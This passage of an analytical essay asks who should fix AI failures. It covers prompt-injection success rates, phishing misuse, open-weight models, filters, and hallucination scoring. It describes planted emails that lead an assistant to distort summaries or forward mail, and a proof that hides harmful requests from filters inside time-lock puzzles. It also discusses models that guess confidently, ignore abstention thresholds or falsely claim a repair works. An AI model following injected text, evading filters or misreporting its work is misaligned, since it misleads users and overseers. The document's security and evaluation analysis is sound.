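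The safeguards made a larger difference than the choice of model, and the weakest model with safeguards did better than the strongest model without them. But these are older models, and the gap between them is small compared with the improvement since. The result also doesn't directly support the NCSC's recommendation, because Anthropic's injection safeguards include probes that inspect incoming text for signs of an attack, whereas David C puts more weight on limits that work even when nobody recognises an attack.

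### How much a low rate depends on the test

An agent's surroundings can change the attack success rate as much as its training does. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 would have succeeded 98% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, so a company can learn little about its own scenario from an average over all of them.

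Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern at much lower rates. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. An email assistant that works through tools belongs in the last group.

Attack success rates also depend on which attacks the testers know. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks had been added to the benchmark. The rate probably rose because the newer attacks were harder to resist, not because Opus 5 had become less resistant. A company that relied on the first figure when buying the model would have underestimated its risk.

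The same article said that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. But Anthropic notes that browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still work on more recent models when the extra safeguards are off. A company that runs the model in its own software shouldn't assume that every attack will fail there too.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack could not have succeeded. A replication study cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* recommends that testers report whether the attacker's goal was feasible and whether the agent had the tools to achieve it. An assistant without permission to send mail will fail to forward messages however it was trained.

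### Does the fix have to be outside the model?

The token-stream argument shows that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but not how often a trained model will confuse the two. A human secretary also reads the manager's orders and strangers' letters in the same language, and the employer relies on the secretary's judgement without expecting it to be perfect. David C's main claim is that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, which leaves open whether training could make the remaining risk small enough to accept.

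Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also point out that researchers have spent over a decade trying to stop small, deliberate changes to images from fooling computer vision systems, and the problem remains open. This is a good reason to doubt that training will soon guarantee protection against prompt injection, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can make successful attacks rare. The attack success rate on Gray Swan's test has already fallen from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

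Nobody has shown that training can't provide a guarantee against prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data inside a model as an open research problem, "if attainable". The open questions are how to define the separation precisely and whether anyone could build a practical model that provably follows it. Until someone can, a developer who needs a guarantee has to get it from the surrounding system.

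Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends partly on what an attacker can do with it. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, an email sent to a thousand assistants would compromise about one of them. But the average would be the same if one email in a thousand worked nearly every time and the rest never did, and an attacker who found that email could send it to everyone. Five successes in 7,124 runs are too few to tell which case is closer to the truth.

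How much damage an attack could do also matters. An attack success rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable for an assistant that can only save drafts, because the manager still has to press "send". It probably isn't tolerable for one that can transfer the shop's money, since attackers can keep trying and a single success could be ruinous.

The surrounding system can't stop every injection either, so "must be fixed outside the model" is wrong for part of the problem. The stranger's email might tell the quarantined model to leave a customer's complaint out of the summary. This sends no mail outside the shop and breaks no rule, and the interpreter can't tell a misleading summary from an accurate one. Having the model read each message separately would limit the damage, but apart from the manager checking the originals, the main protection is a model that ignores the planted text.

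The claim does hold where the shop needs certainty, as it did for the lamp refund. To guarantee that no stranger's email can make the assistant forward internal messages, the shop needs a restriction outside the weights. It would be sensible to combine that restriction with a well-trained model, because the restriction would rarely interfere with an assistant that mostly writes to a few known people, and the training comes with the model.

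The hardest case is an assistant that must read mail from strangers, search confidential records and reply without anyone's approval. A rule about who may receive what would block many of the replies the assistant is meant to write if it were strict, and would leave the shop relying on the model if it were loose. David C advises that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining security risk. The shop's management has to decide whether that applies here, because neither the model's developer nor the shop's engineers can settle it.

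## Phishing emails and other misuse that the model cannot recognise

In prompt injection, an outsider turns a model against its user, whereas in misuse the user is the attacker and the model may do exactly what the user asks. Suppose a criminal who wants the banking password of the lamp shop's bookkeeper asks a chatbot for a polite email from a supplier about an overdue invoice, with a link for viewing it. The chatbot writes a good one. The shop may lose its money even though neither the model nor its software has malfunctioned. The MIT repository's domain for malicious actors and misuse fits this case but doesn't identify who could have prevented the theft.

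In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of phishing to argue that making models safer will not solve the problem of misuse that the models cannot recognise.

### An email with nothing wrong in it

Their argument has five steps:

1. A phishing email is an ordinary email. It mentions something urgent and asks the reader to click a link or open an attachment, as many honest emails do.
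2. The malice is in the web page or the attachment.
3. The model sees neither, because the attacker doesn't have to show them to it.
4. The model therefore can't tell the criminal's request from a real supplier's. It has to help both or refuse both.
5. If it helps both, the criminal gets the email. If it refuses both, it becomes useless for marketing and most other correspondence.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside models, at the places where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which can check the link and work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

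The essay describes the same gap in other kinds of misuse. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise news stories for a propagandist, who would add misleading context afterwards. Someone trying to make a bioweapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a model could be sure of not helping only by refusing all bioengineering questions.

The third step is convincing for a chatbot that only writes text. But an agent can collect names, build a fake login page, and write and send the emails, and an attacker who gives it the whole job lets it see that page. The attacker can split the work between separate sessions or different models, but that takes more effort. The fourth step also assumes a careful attacker, since a model can easily refuse someone who says the email is for stealing a password. So training a model to refuse will stop careless criminals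 and slow down some others, but anyone who knows what to leave out of the request will still get the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in monitoring by the company that hosts a model. The company can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request separately, and it can use an attack that has already happened as evidence of what the account's owner intended. This monitoring happens outside the model's weights, but it may still be the developer's job. The category "outside the model" therefore includes fixes that very different parties are responsible for, from the model's host to the company that filters the bookkeeper's email.

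Giving the email company responsibility for the fix is awkward because, although it can block the link, it had no part in building the model and earns nothing from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of such defences, though they see no legal way to make developers pay. Recording the remedy layer would correctly assign the work to the email company, but it would not settle who should pay for it.

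### Where refusing too much is acceptable

The essay accepts that some output is harmful however it is used. Its main example is child sexual abuse material, which models should refuse to produce. Another example is copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images of people who had not consented as a third exception, then withdrew it after a reader objected. A model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented, just as it cannot determine what is behind the link in an email. They added that many developers still refuse all requests for nude images, and that this is a worthwhile trade-off.

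This correction weakens the general argument more than the essay acknowledges. The model lacks context in both cases, but a blanket refusal is sensible for nude images and absurd for emails, because refusing emails would block much more legitimate use. Missing context alone therefore doesn't show that the fix has to be made outside the model.

The essay is mainly about misuse and presents its argument as weaker for accidents, bias and prompt injection. In the lamp refund example, the argument is weaker because a model whose instructions state the limit already has the information it needs to refuse the customer.

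### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher in AI law, replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks it makes several important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, some interventions make sense at the level of the model, and others belong at the level of the system or the context of deployment. Choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and he considers blanket statements that exclude either level unhelpful.

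Part of the dispute is about what "model property" means. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that examining a model alone is usually not enough to judge safety. O'Keefe argues that changing a model is sometimes worthwhile. Both can be right. For example, whether an email assistant is dangerous depends on what it can send and to whom, but training it to ignore planted instructions still helps. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless.

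Narayanan and Kapoor presume that defences against misuse belong outside the model, with a few exceptions, whereas O'Keefe would decide each case without a presumption. The presumption gives the right answer for phishing, but would have given the wrong one for nude images if developers had applied it mechanically. O'Keefe's approach avoids that mistake but gives little guidance to someone who has to choose. The two examples suggest asking more specifically how much legitimate use a refusal would block and how easily an attacker can hide whatever makes the request harmful.

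The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many criticisms of model-centred rules compelling, but also gives the main argument for such rules. A change during training or release can reduce the risk from every later use, including uses the developer never hears about. That argument should be strongest when the developer has no control over later uses.

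### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. The developers can't monitor or recall those copies. The table compares defences for hosted and published models. It is an interpretation based on the arguments above.

| Defence | Who applies it | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
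| Leave dangerous material out of training | Developer | Works as far as the skill depends on that material | The same, until someone trains the skill back in |
| Train the model to refuse | Developer | Works against careless attackers | The same, until someone trains the refusals away |
| Filter requests and monitor accounts | Whoever runs the model | Available | Absent if the attacker runs the model |
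| Scan email, block bad links, repair vulnerable software | Potential victims and their suppliers | Available | Available |

Publishing the weights mainly removes the defences in the third row. Narayanan and Kapoor call monitoring a notable safety advantage of closed models, so one of their preferred remedies is unavailable here. O'Keefe's case for sometimes changing the model becomes stronger, because the developer has little else to change. But Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that other companies and individuals can compromise a model's safety features by modifying it, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective.

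That leaves the defences in the last row. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it impedes beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. They recommend also reducing the damage a capability does once it has spread. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion for a different reason. The phishing argument relies on information the model lacks, but this one would apply even if the model could recognise every misuse, because an attacker could use another model.

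### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested how much a developer can achieve by changing the weights before publishing them. Its earlier model, Kimi K3, had little protection against misuse. The British and American governments' testing institutes examined it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder, in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, reports that K3 helped with offensive operations and with developing exploits (programs or inputs that use a flaw in software to break into it) without refusing.

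Moonshot tried to reduce the next model's dangerous knowledge, though it could have trained the model to refuse instead. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it will share it, and refusal training affects only the second. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stages in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company found that hacking ability had risen steadily as post-training increased, and that it came from security material mixed into general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

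The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The scores below are from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

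| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro gives unusually good evidence about a remedy, because Moonshot trained the model both with and without the cuts. The cuts worked in that they doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the new skill survived. Without the cuts, the model gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

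The most likely reason is that breaking into software draws on the same abilities as writing and repairing it. CTC Sentinel makes a similar point about chemistry, that a system that reasons like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives. A developer can remove lessons in hacking, but removing the rest of the skill might require making the model a worse programmer. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so the removal probably left in place whatever K3 had already learned about security.

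Removing data is a partial remedy here. It might work better for rarer knowledge that is easier to separate from ordinary work than hacking is from programming. Removal should also be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because someone would have to teach the model a missing skill, not just make it willing to use one it has. A good test would be to train the released model on public security material and measure how soon its score returns to 90.5%. Outsiders need the weights to try this, which Moonshot planned to release by 4 November. To repeat the original comparison, they would also need the uncut version and Moonshot's in-house test.

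Cutting the model's hacking ability also makes it less useful to defenders. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports the company's view that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody reviews. An engineer looking for a flaw to repair and a criminal looking for one to exploit may give the model the same code and the same request. As with the phishing email, the model has no information that distinguishes them, so removing the skill takes it away from both.

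Moonshot justifies releasing the model by comparing it with others, saying it does not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow. By this standard, the cuts matter more than the 9.5-point drop on Moonshot's test suggests, because they moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. However, Moonshot also compares K3.1 Pro with closed models, whose hosts can monitor and suspend accounts. An open model that is slightly weaker than a closed one can still add risk, because nobody monitors the people who run it.

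Marginal risk also has to be remeasured as models improve. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little cybersecurity risk, referring to automated detection of flaws. A model meant for open release now solves four fifths of a set of real exploit tasks. If every developer uses a rival's model as the baseline, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

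### A filter with less time than the model

A company that hosts its own model can surround it with filters, which check requests before the model receives them and answers before users do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that such filters can't always work. Their main result assumes the following:

- The model is powerful and untrusted, and some prompts make it produce harmful answers.
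- The filter runs much faster than the model. It can learn from the model's answers but can't see its weights.
- The filter has to let ordinary prompts through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time.

In a well-known puzzle of this type, the solver squares a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes whose product is that large number, and can use them to compute the answer without doing all the squarings. Everyone else is believed to have to do the squarings one after another.

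In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that is the solution to a puzzle. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt by encoding them in arbitrary choices of wording. The model runs for long enough to recover the puzzle, solve it and carry out the request. The filter runs too briefly to do this, and no algorithm that fast can distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

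A second result is that, for some models and kinds of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it has more running time than the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment.

The proofs show that some models defeat every such filter, but Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct are contrived, since an ordinary chatbot does not search prompts for hidden puzzles. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, especially around a model from an untrusted source, but it gives little indication of how many real attacks a filter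 will miss.

The result also doesn't apply to every remedy outside the model. Ball and colleagues note that filtering answers is trivial when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. For example, no hidden message in a customer's complaint can get past the lamp shop's refund cap. An email scanner is in a similar position, because a phishing message eventually has to lead to a harmful page, which the scanner can check. The theorem is most relevant to harms that are hard to recognise even after reading the answer, such as a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Someone has to examine or change the model itself to address those harms, as O'Keefe's position allows.

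### The factory-gate fallacy

*Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* (2026), an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, argues that every organisation that deploys AI needs its own experts in AI safety and security, rather than relying on the model. It uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that a manufacturer can finish the safety work before the product leaves the factory.

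Most of the evidence comes from older industries. Airlines have safety departments even though other companies build the aircraft. Hospitals report harmful effects of drugs that did not appear in trials. After the financial crisis, American regulators told banks to manage the risk of errors in their mathematical models, including those they had bought. These precedents show that users of dangerous products need expertise, but not that manufacturers need less, since aircraft and drugs also have to pass demanding tests before sale. The essay accepts that some work has to stay with AI developers. Research on a model's internals requires access to them, and only the company that runs a model can see patterns of attack across all its customers.

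*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is about where expertise should be, which can differ from where the fix has to be made. It describes a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning. Hospitals were well placed to discover this failure, but Epic had to correct it by rebuilding the model without that signal.

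The European Union's AI Act also divides responsibility between makers and users. According to the factory-gate essay, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it under its own authority. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use, and Annex III lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring, hiring and critical infrastructure. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to have competent people oversee them, to monitor their operation, to make sure the input data is relevant, and to keep logs. A deployer can do all of this without changing the model's weights, so its duties match its powers fairly well.

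Article 25 gives a deployer the heavier duties of a provider if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or starts using another system for a high-risk purpose. Suppose the lamp shop starts selling on credit and uses its rented model to decide which customers qualify. The shop now has a provider's duties for a system whose weights it cannot change. It can still test the system, restrict it or stop using it, but if the model treats some customers unfairly, the shop may need the developer's help to correct that.

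The Knight First Amendment Institute criticises the Act for mostly letting providers and deployers assess their own risks without outside involvement, except for safety components of products. It also argues that designers can't predict every use, and cites as a precedent the car industry, where carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even when a contract forbids it. By analogy, an AI developer could not avoid responsibility for foreseeable misuse simply by prohibiting it in the terms of service.

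Neither set of duties affects the people who matter most in the phishing case. A criminal who runs a downloaded model won't keep logs or appoint a supervisor. The company that filters the bookkeeper's email is best placed to stop the attack, but it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the model that wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That would help when the criminal rents access from a hosting company, but the email filter would still be the main defence when the criminal uses a private computer.

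## Confident false answers: training, product design or the way tests are scored

Confident false answers may be fixable in more than one place. They look like faults in the model, unlike phishing emails, which can do harm even though nothing is wrong with the model that wrote them. If the lamp shop's chatbot gives a customer a precise but wrong birth date for a lamp's designer, most people would say the model hallucinated and expect its developer to fix it. There is evidence that changes to the software around a model also affect how often this happens, and one influential argument is that the remedy is to change how the whole field scores its tests.

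### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues partly attribute confident false answers to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn someone's birthday only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of birthdays a model gets wrong after pretraining should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

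Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do this, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p*, while declining scores 0, so even a wild guess raises the expected score.

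Now suppose the test deducts *k* points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). A test designer who wants models to answer only above some confidence threshold *t* can therefore set the penalty at *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*):

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 |
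| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so it should answer.

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores higher on a test. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions reliably. One declines the remaining 40, and the other guesses and gets eight of them right. Under ordinary scoring, the guesser wins by 68 points to 60. If 3 points are deducted for each wrong answer, the guesser loses 96 points for its 32 wrong answers and finishes on −28, while the cautious model still has 60.

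### Changing the tests

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its grading scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that another specialised test for hallucinations would not solve the problem. A single test is enough to stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests, whereas declining to answer lowers its scores on almost all of them. The paper therefore proposes that the mainstream tests companies already compete on state a confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. This fix is institutional, because it has to be made by the people who write benchmarks and run leaderboards.

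The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the tests cause. Nobody has yet changed the main benchmarks and measured the effect on models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and a developer has some interest in attributing the problem to other people's tests when it could also train its models differently.

Some scoring has changed since. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that deducts points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, much as Kalai and colleagues did, that a test without a penalty encourages models and their developers to attempt every question. The test now counts for 15% of the company's main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

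That split creates an incentive against unlikely guesses. If the 5% is based on one minus the hallucination rate defined below, a model that already answers half the questions correctly gains from a few extra guesses only if each is more than 50% likely to be right. But the incentive applies to a small part of the index. Its software tests, for example, score an attempt on whether it passes, so a failed attempt scores no worse than no attempt.

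This may be deliberate. Artificial Analysis argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in work such as coding. Kalai and colleagues want confidence thresholds in SWE-bench, a popular test of software repairs. Artificial Analysis has the better case where an automatic check will easily catch a bad repair. Its case is weaker where nobody will check the result, and falsely claiming that a repair works is harmful either way.

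The scoring rules changed more sharply on a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey. The current version gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion.

### Models that ignore the stated threshold

A model may not follow a stated threshold. A revised version of the scoring argument, published in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), included a case study of four leading models. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

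*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined this more closely with 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training. With a threshold of 75%, they declined an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with that line in place barely changed the average (it fell by 0.8 percentage points), so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold.

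The models' choices still barely depended on the threshold even when they did not have to judge their own chances of being right. Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.037.

Moon's results count against using the rule as a quick change to the scaffold. The lamp shop could make its chatbot decline far more often by adding a line to the instructions, but it would lose many good answers. When forced to answer, Moon's models got 35% to 61% of the questions right, but with the added line they attempted only 9%.

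The results are weaker evidence against Kalai and colleagues' main proposal, which is to change the tests so that developers train for them. It is not yet clear whether that training works. Moon trained one model on two thresholds, and it did not consistently follow other thresholds. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method intended to make models adjust their decisions to a stated target, after an earlier method had failed to make models behave differently for different targets.

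### How often models guess

The best evidence that training matters comes from comparing models on the same questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by the total of its wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are false.

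Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% in November 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The model also had the second-highest accuracy of any tested. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The table converts the last three into approximate results per 100 questions. The figure of 65 correct answers for Claude Opus 5.5 was calculated from its published net score and hallucination rate. The final column applies a penalty of 3 to the same answers.

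| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Published net score (penalty 1) | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first when wrong answers carry no penalty, second with a penalty of 1 and last with a penalty of 3. A model told about the higher penalty might answer fewer questions, so the last column is only an illustration. Someone who can easily check each answer might prefer Opus 5.5, which gets about 17 more questions right than Argon. For a shop whose customers will believe whatever its chatbot says, Opus 5.5's roughly 15 extra wrong answers could matter more.

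A low rate therefore doesn't mean that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier version of the test. Accuracy and guessing can also rise together. Carbon answered ten more questions in every 100 correctly than Argon, but its hallucination rate was nearly three times as high.

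These differences show that a developer can greatly reduce guessing while most benchmarks still reward it. They also give the scoring argument some support, because Argon's caution seems to have lowered its accuracy score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy was five points lower than an older Gemini model's, perhaps partly because Argon made fewer lucky guesses. Argon still matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall index, and the company attributes part of the gain to Argon's lower hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream tests to reward models in this way, though the result doesn't show that Google trained Argon with the index in mind.

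The rates depend heavily on the test. Argon's fell from 15% to 4% between the September version and the revised October one, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% later the same day, Fortune (2026) reported. Rates of 2% and 50% for the same model can't measure the same thing, so a buyer comparing two companies' rates needs to know how each was calculated.

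### Checking answers before the customer sees them

A company that can't retrain its model can put a check between the model and the customer. Moon tested a simple check in which software prompts the model, in a fresh conversation, to judge whether its answer is correct, and records the probability the model assigns to "yes". The software then corrects this probability using questions with known answers, and releases the original answer only if the result is above a set threshold. Because the software makes the comparison, raising the threshold can never let more answers through.

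When Moon calibrated the check on the same questions used for testing, it clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%. Its advantage was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%. When calibrated on one collection of trivia questions and used on another, the check did worse than the instruction at 75%. The lamp shop could therefore use such a check, but it would need many of its own customers' questions with known answers to calibrate it.

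A more elaborate check may also add little to a plain instruction. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain together with a separate gate on the output, using 50 items and three older OpenAI models. With both, the models answered when they should have abstained in 0% to 4% of cases. But the instruction alone had already reduced the rate to 0% for two of the models, and adding the gate only reduced it from 6% to 4% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The two better models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

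### Seven chatbots and the voting deadline

Checks of this kind help when a model is unsure, but may not when it has read an inaccurate web page. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published results from testing seven chatbots and AI search tools with questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

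The results varied more between products than between questions. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Differences in guessing may not explain this, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' October test. The comparison is rough because the chatbots may have run on other models, but it is a reason to look at how each product finds and uses its sources.

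Part of the research used Anthropic's developer interface, which lets other companies' software use the model. In NPR's report on the study, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The testers replied that they had compared answers from the developer interface and the website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

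If the testers are right, the safeguards on the website did little to prevent these errors. A product fix might still work, because safeguards written for other purposes may do nothing about an outdated deadline. A better test would keep the same model and change only its sources, for instance by letting it answer voting questions only from the state election office's current pages. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, but error rates from before and after the changes would be more informative.

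In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post test of six chatbots, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides and found that errors often came from websites with incorrect information, which themselves seemed to have been written with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply trusted election information, but significant errors remained. Training a model to admit uncertainty would probably not prevent errors that come from such websites, because the model has found a page that supports the false answer.

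Declining to answer also leaves voters without help. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A voter who gets no answer can look elsewhere and is better off than one who gets the wrong date, but a chatbot would serve both better by sending them to the election office.

### One symptom, several remedies

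"Hallucination" is a reasonable name for what a user sees, but it covers at least three kinds of failure that need different fixes.

| What went wrong | Example | Change most likely to help | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guessed at a fact it could not recall | Three false birthdays | Training it to decline; scoring that makes declining worthwhile; an answer check | Developer; test designers; product team |
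| The model relied on a wrong or outdated source | A false voting deadline | Better sources and rules for choosing them | Product team; publishers of the information |
| The model reasoned badly about information it had | A miscounted letter | A model that reasons better | Developer, or whoever chooses the model |

In the last example, from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out before answering, counts letters reliably. The two models probably had similar training data, and a search engine would not have helped.

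The three kinds can also combine. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess, so better retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. All three kinds could fall under OWASP's Misinformation entry, which ranked near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident record. A count at that level doesn't show which remedy to fund.

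A team can often tell these causes apart with a few reruns. If the model gives a different answer each time, as it did with the birthday, it is probably guessing. If it gives the same wrong answer and cites a page, someone should read the page. The team can then give the model the correct information and ask again. If the answer is now right, the fault is probably in retrieval. Otherwise, it is probably in the model.

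## Claude's unintended actions on real websites: one incident, several owners

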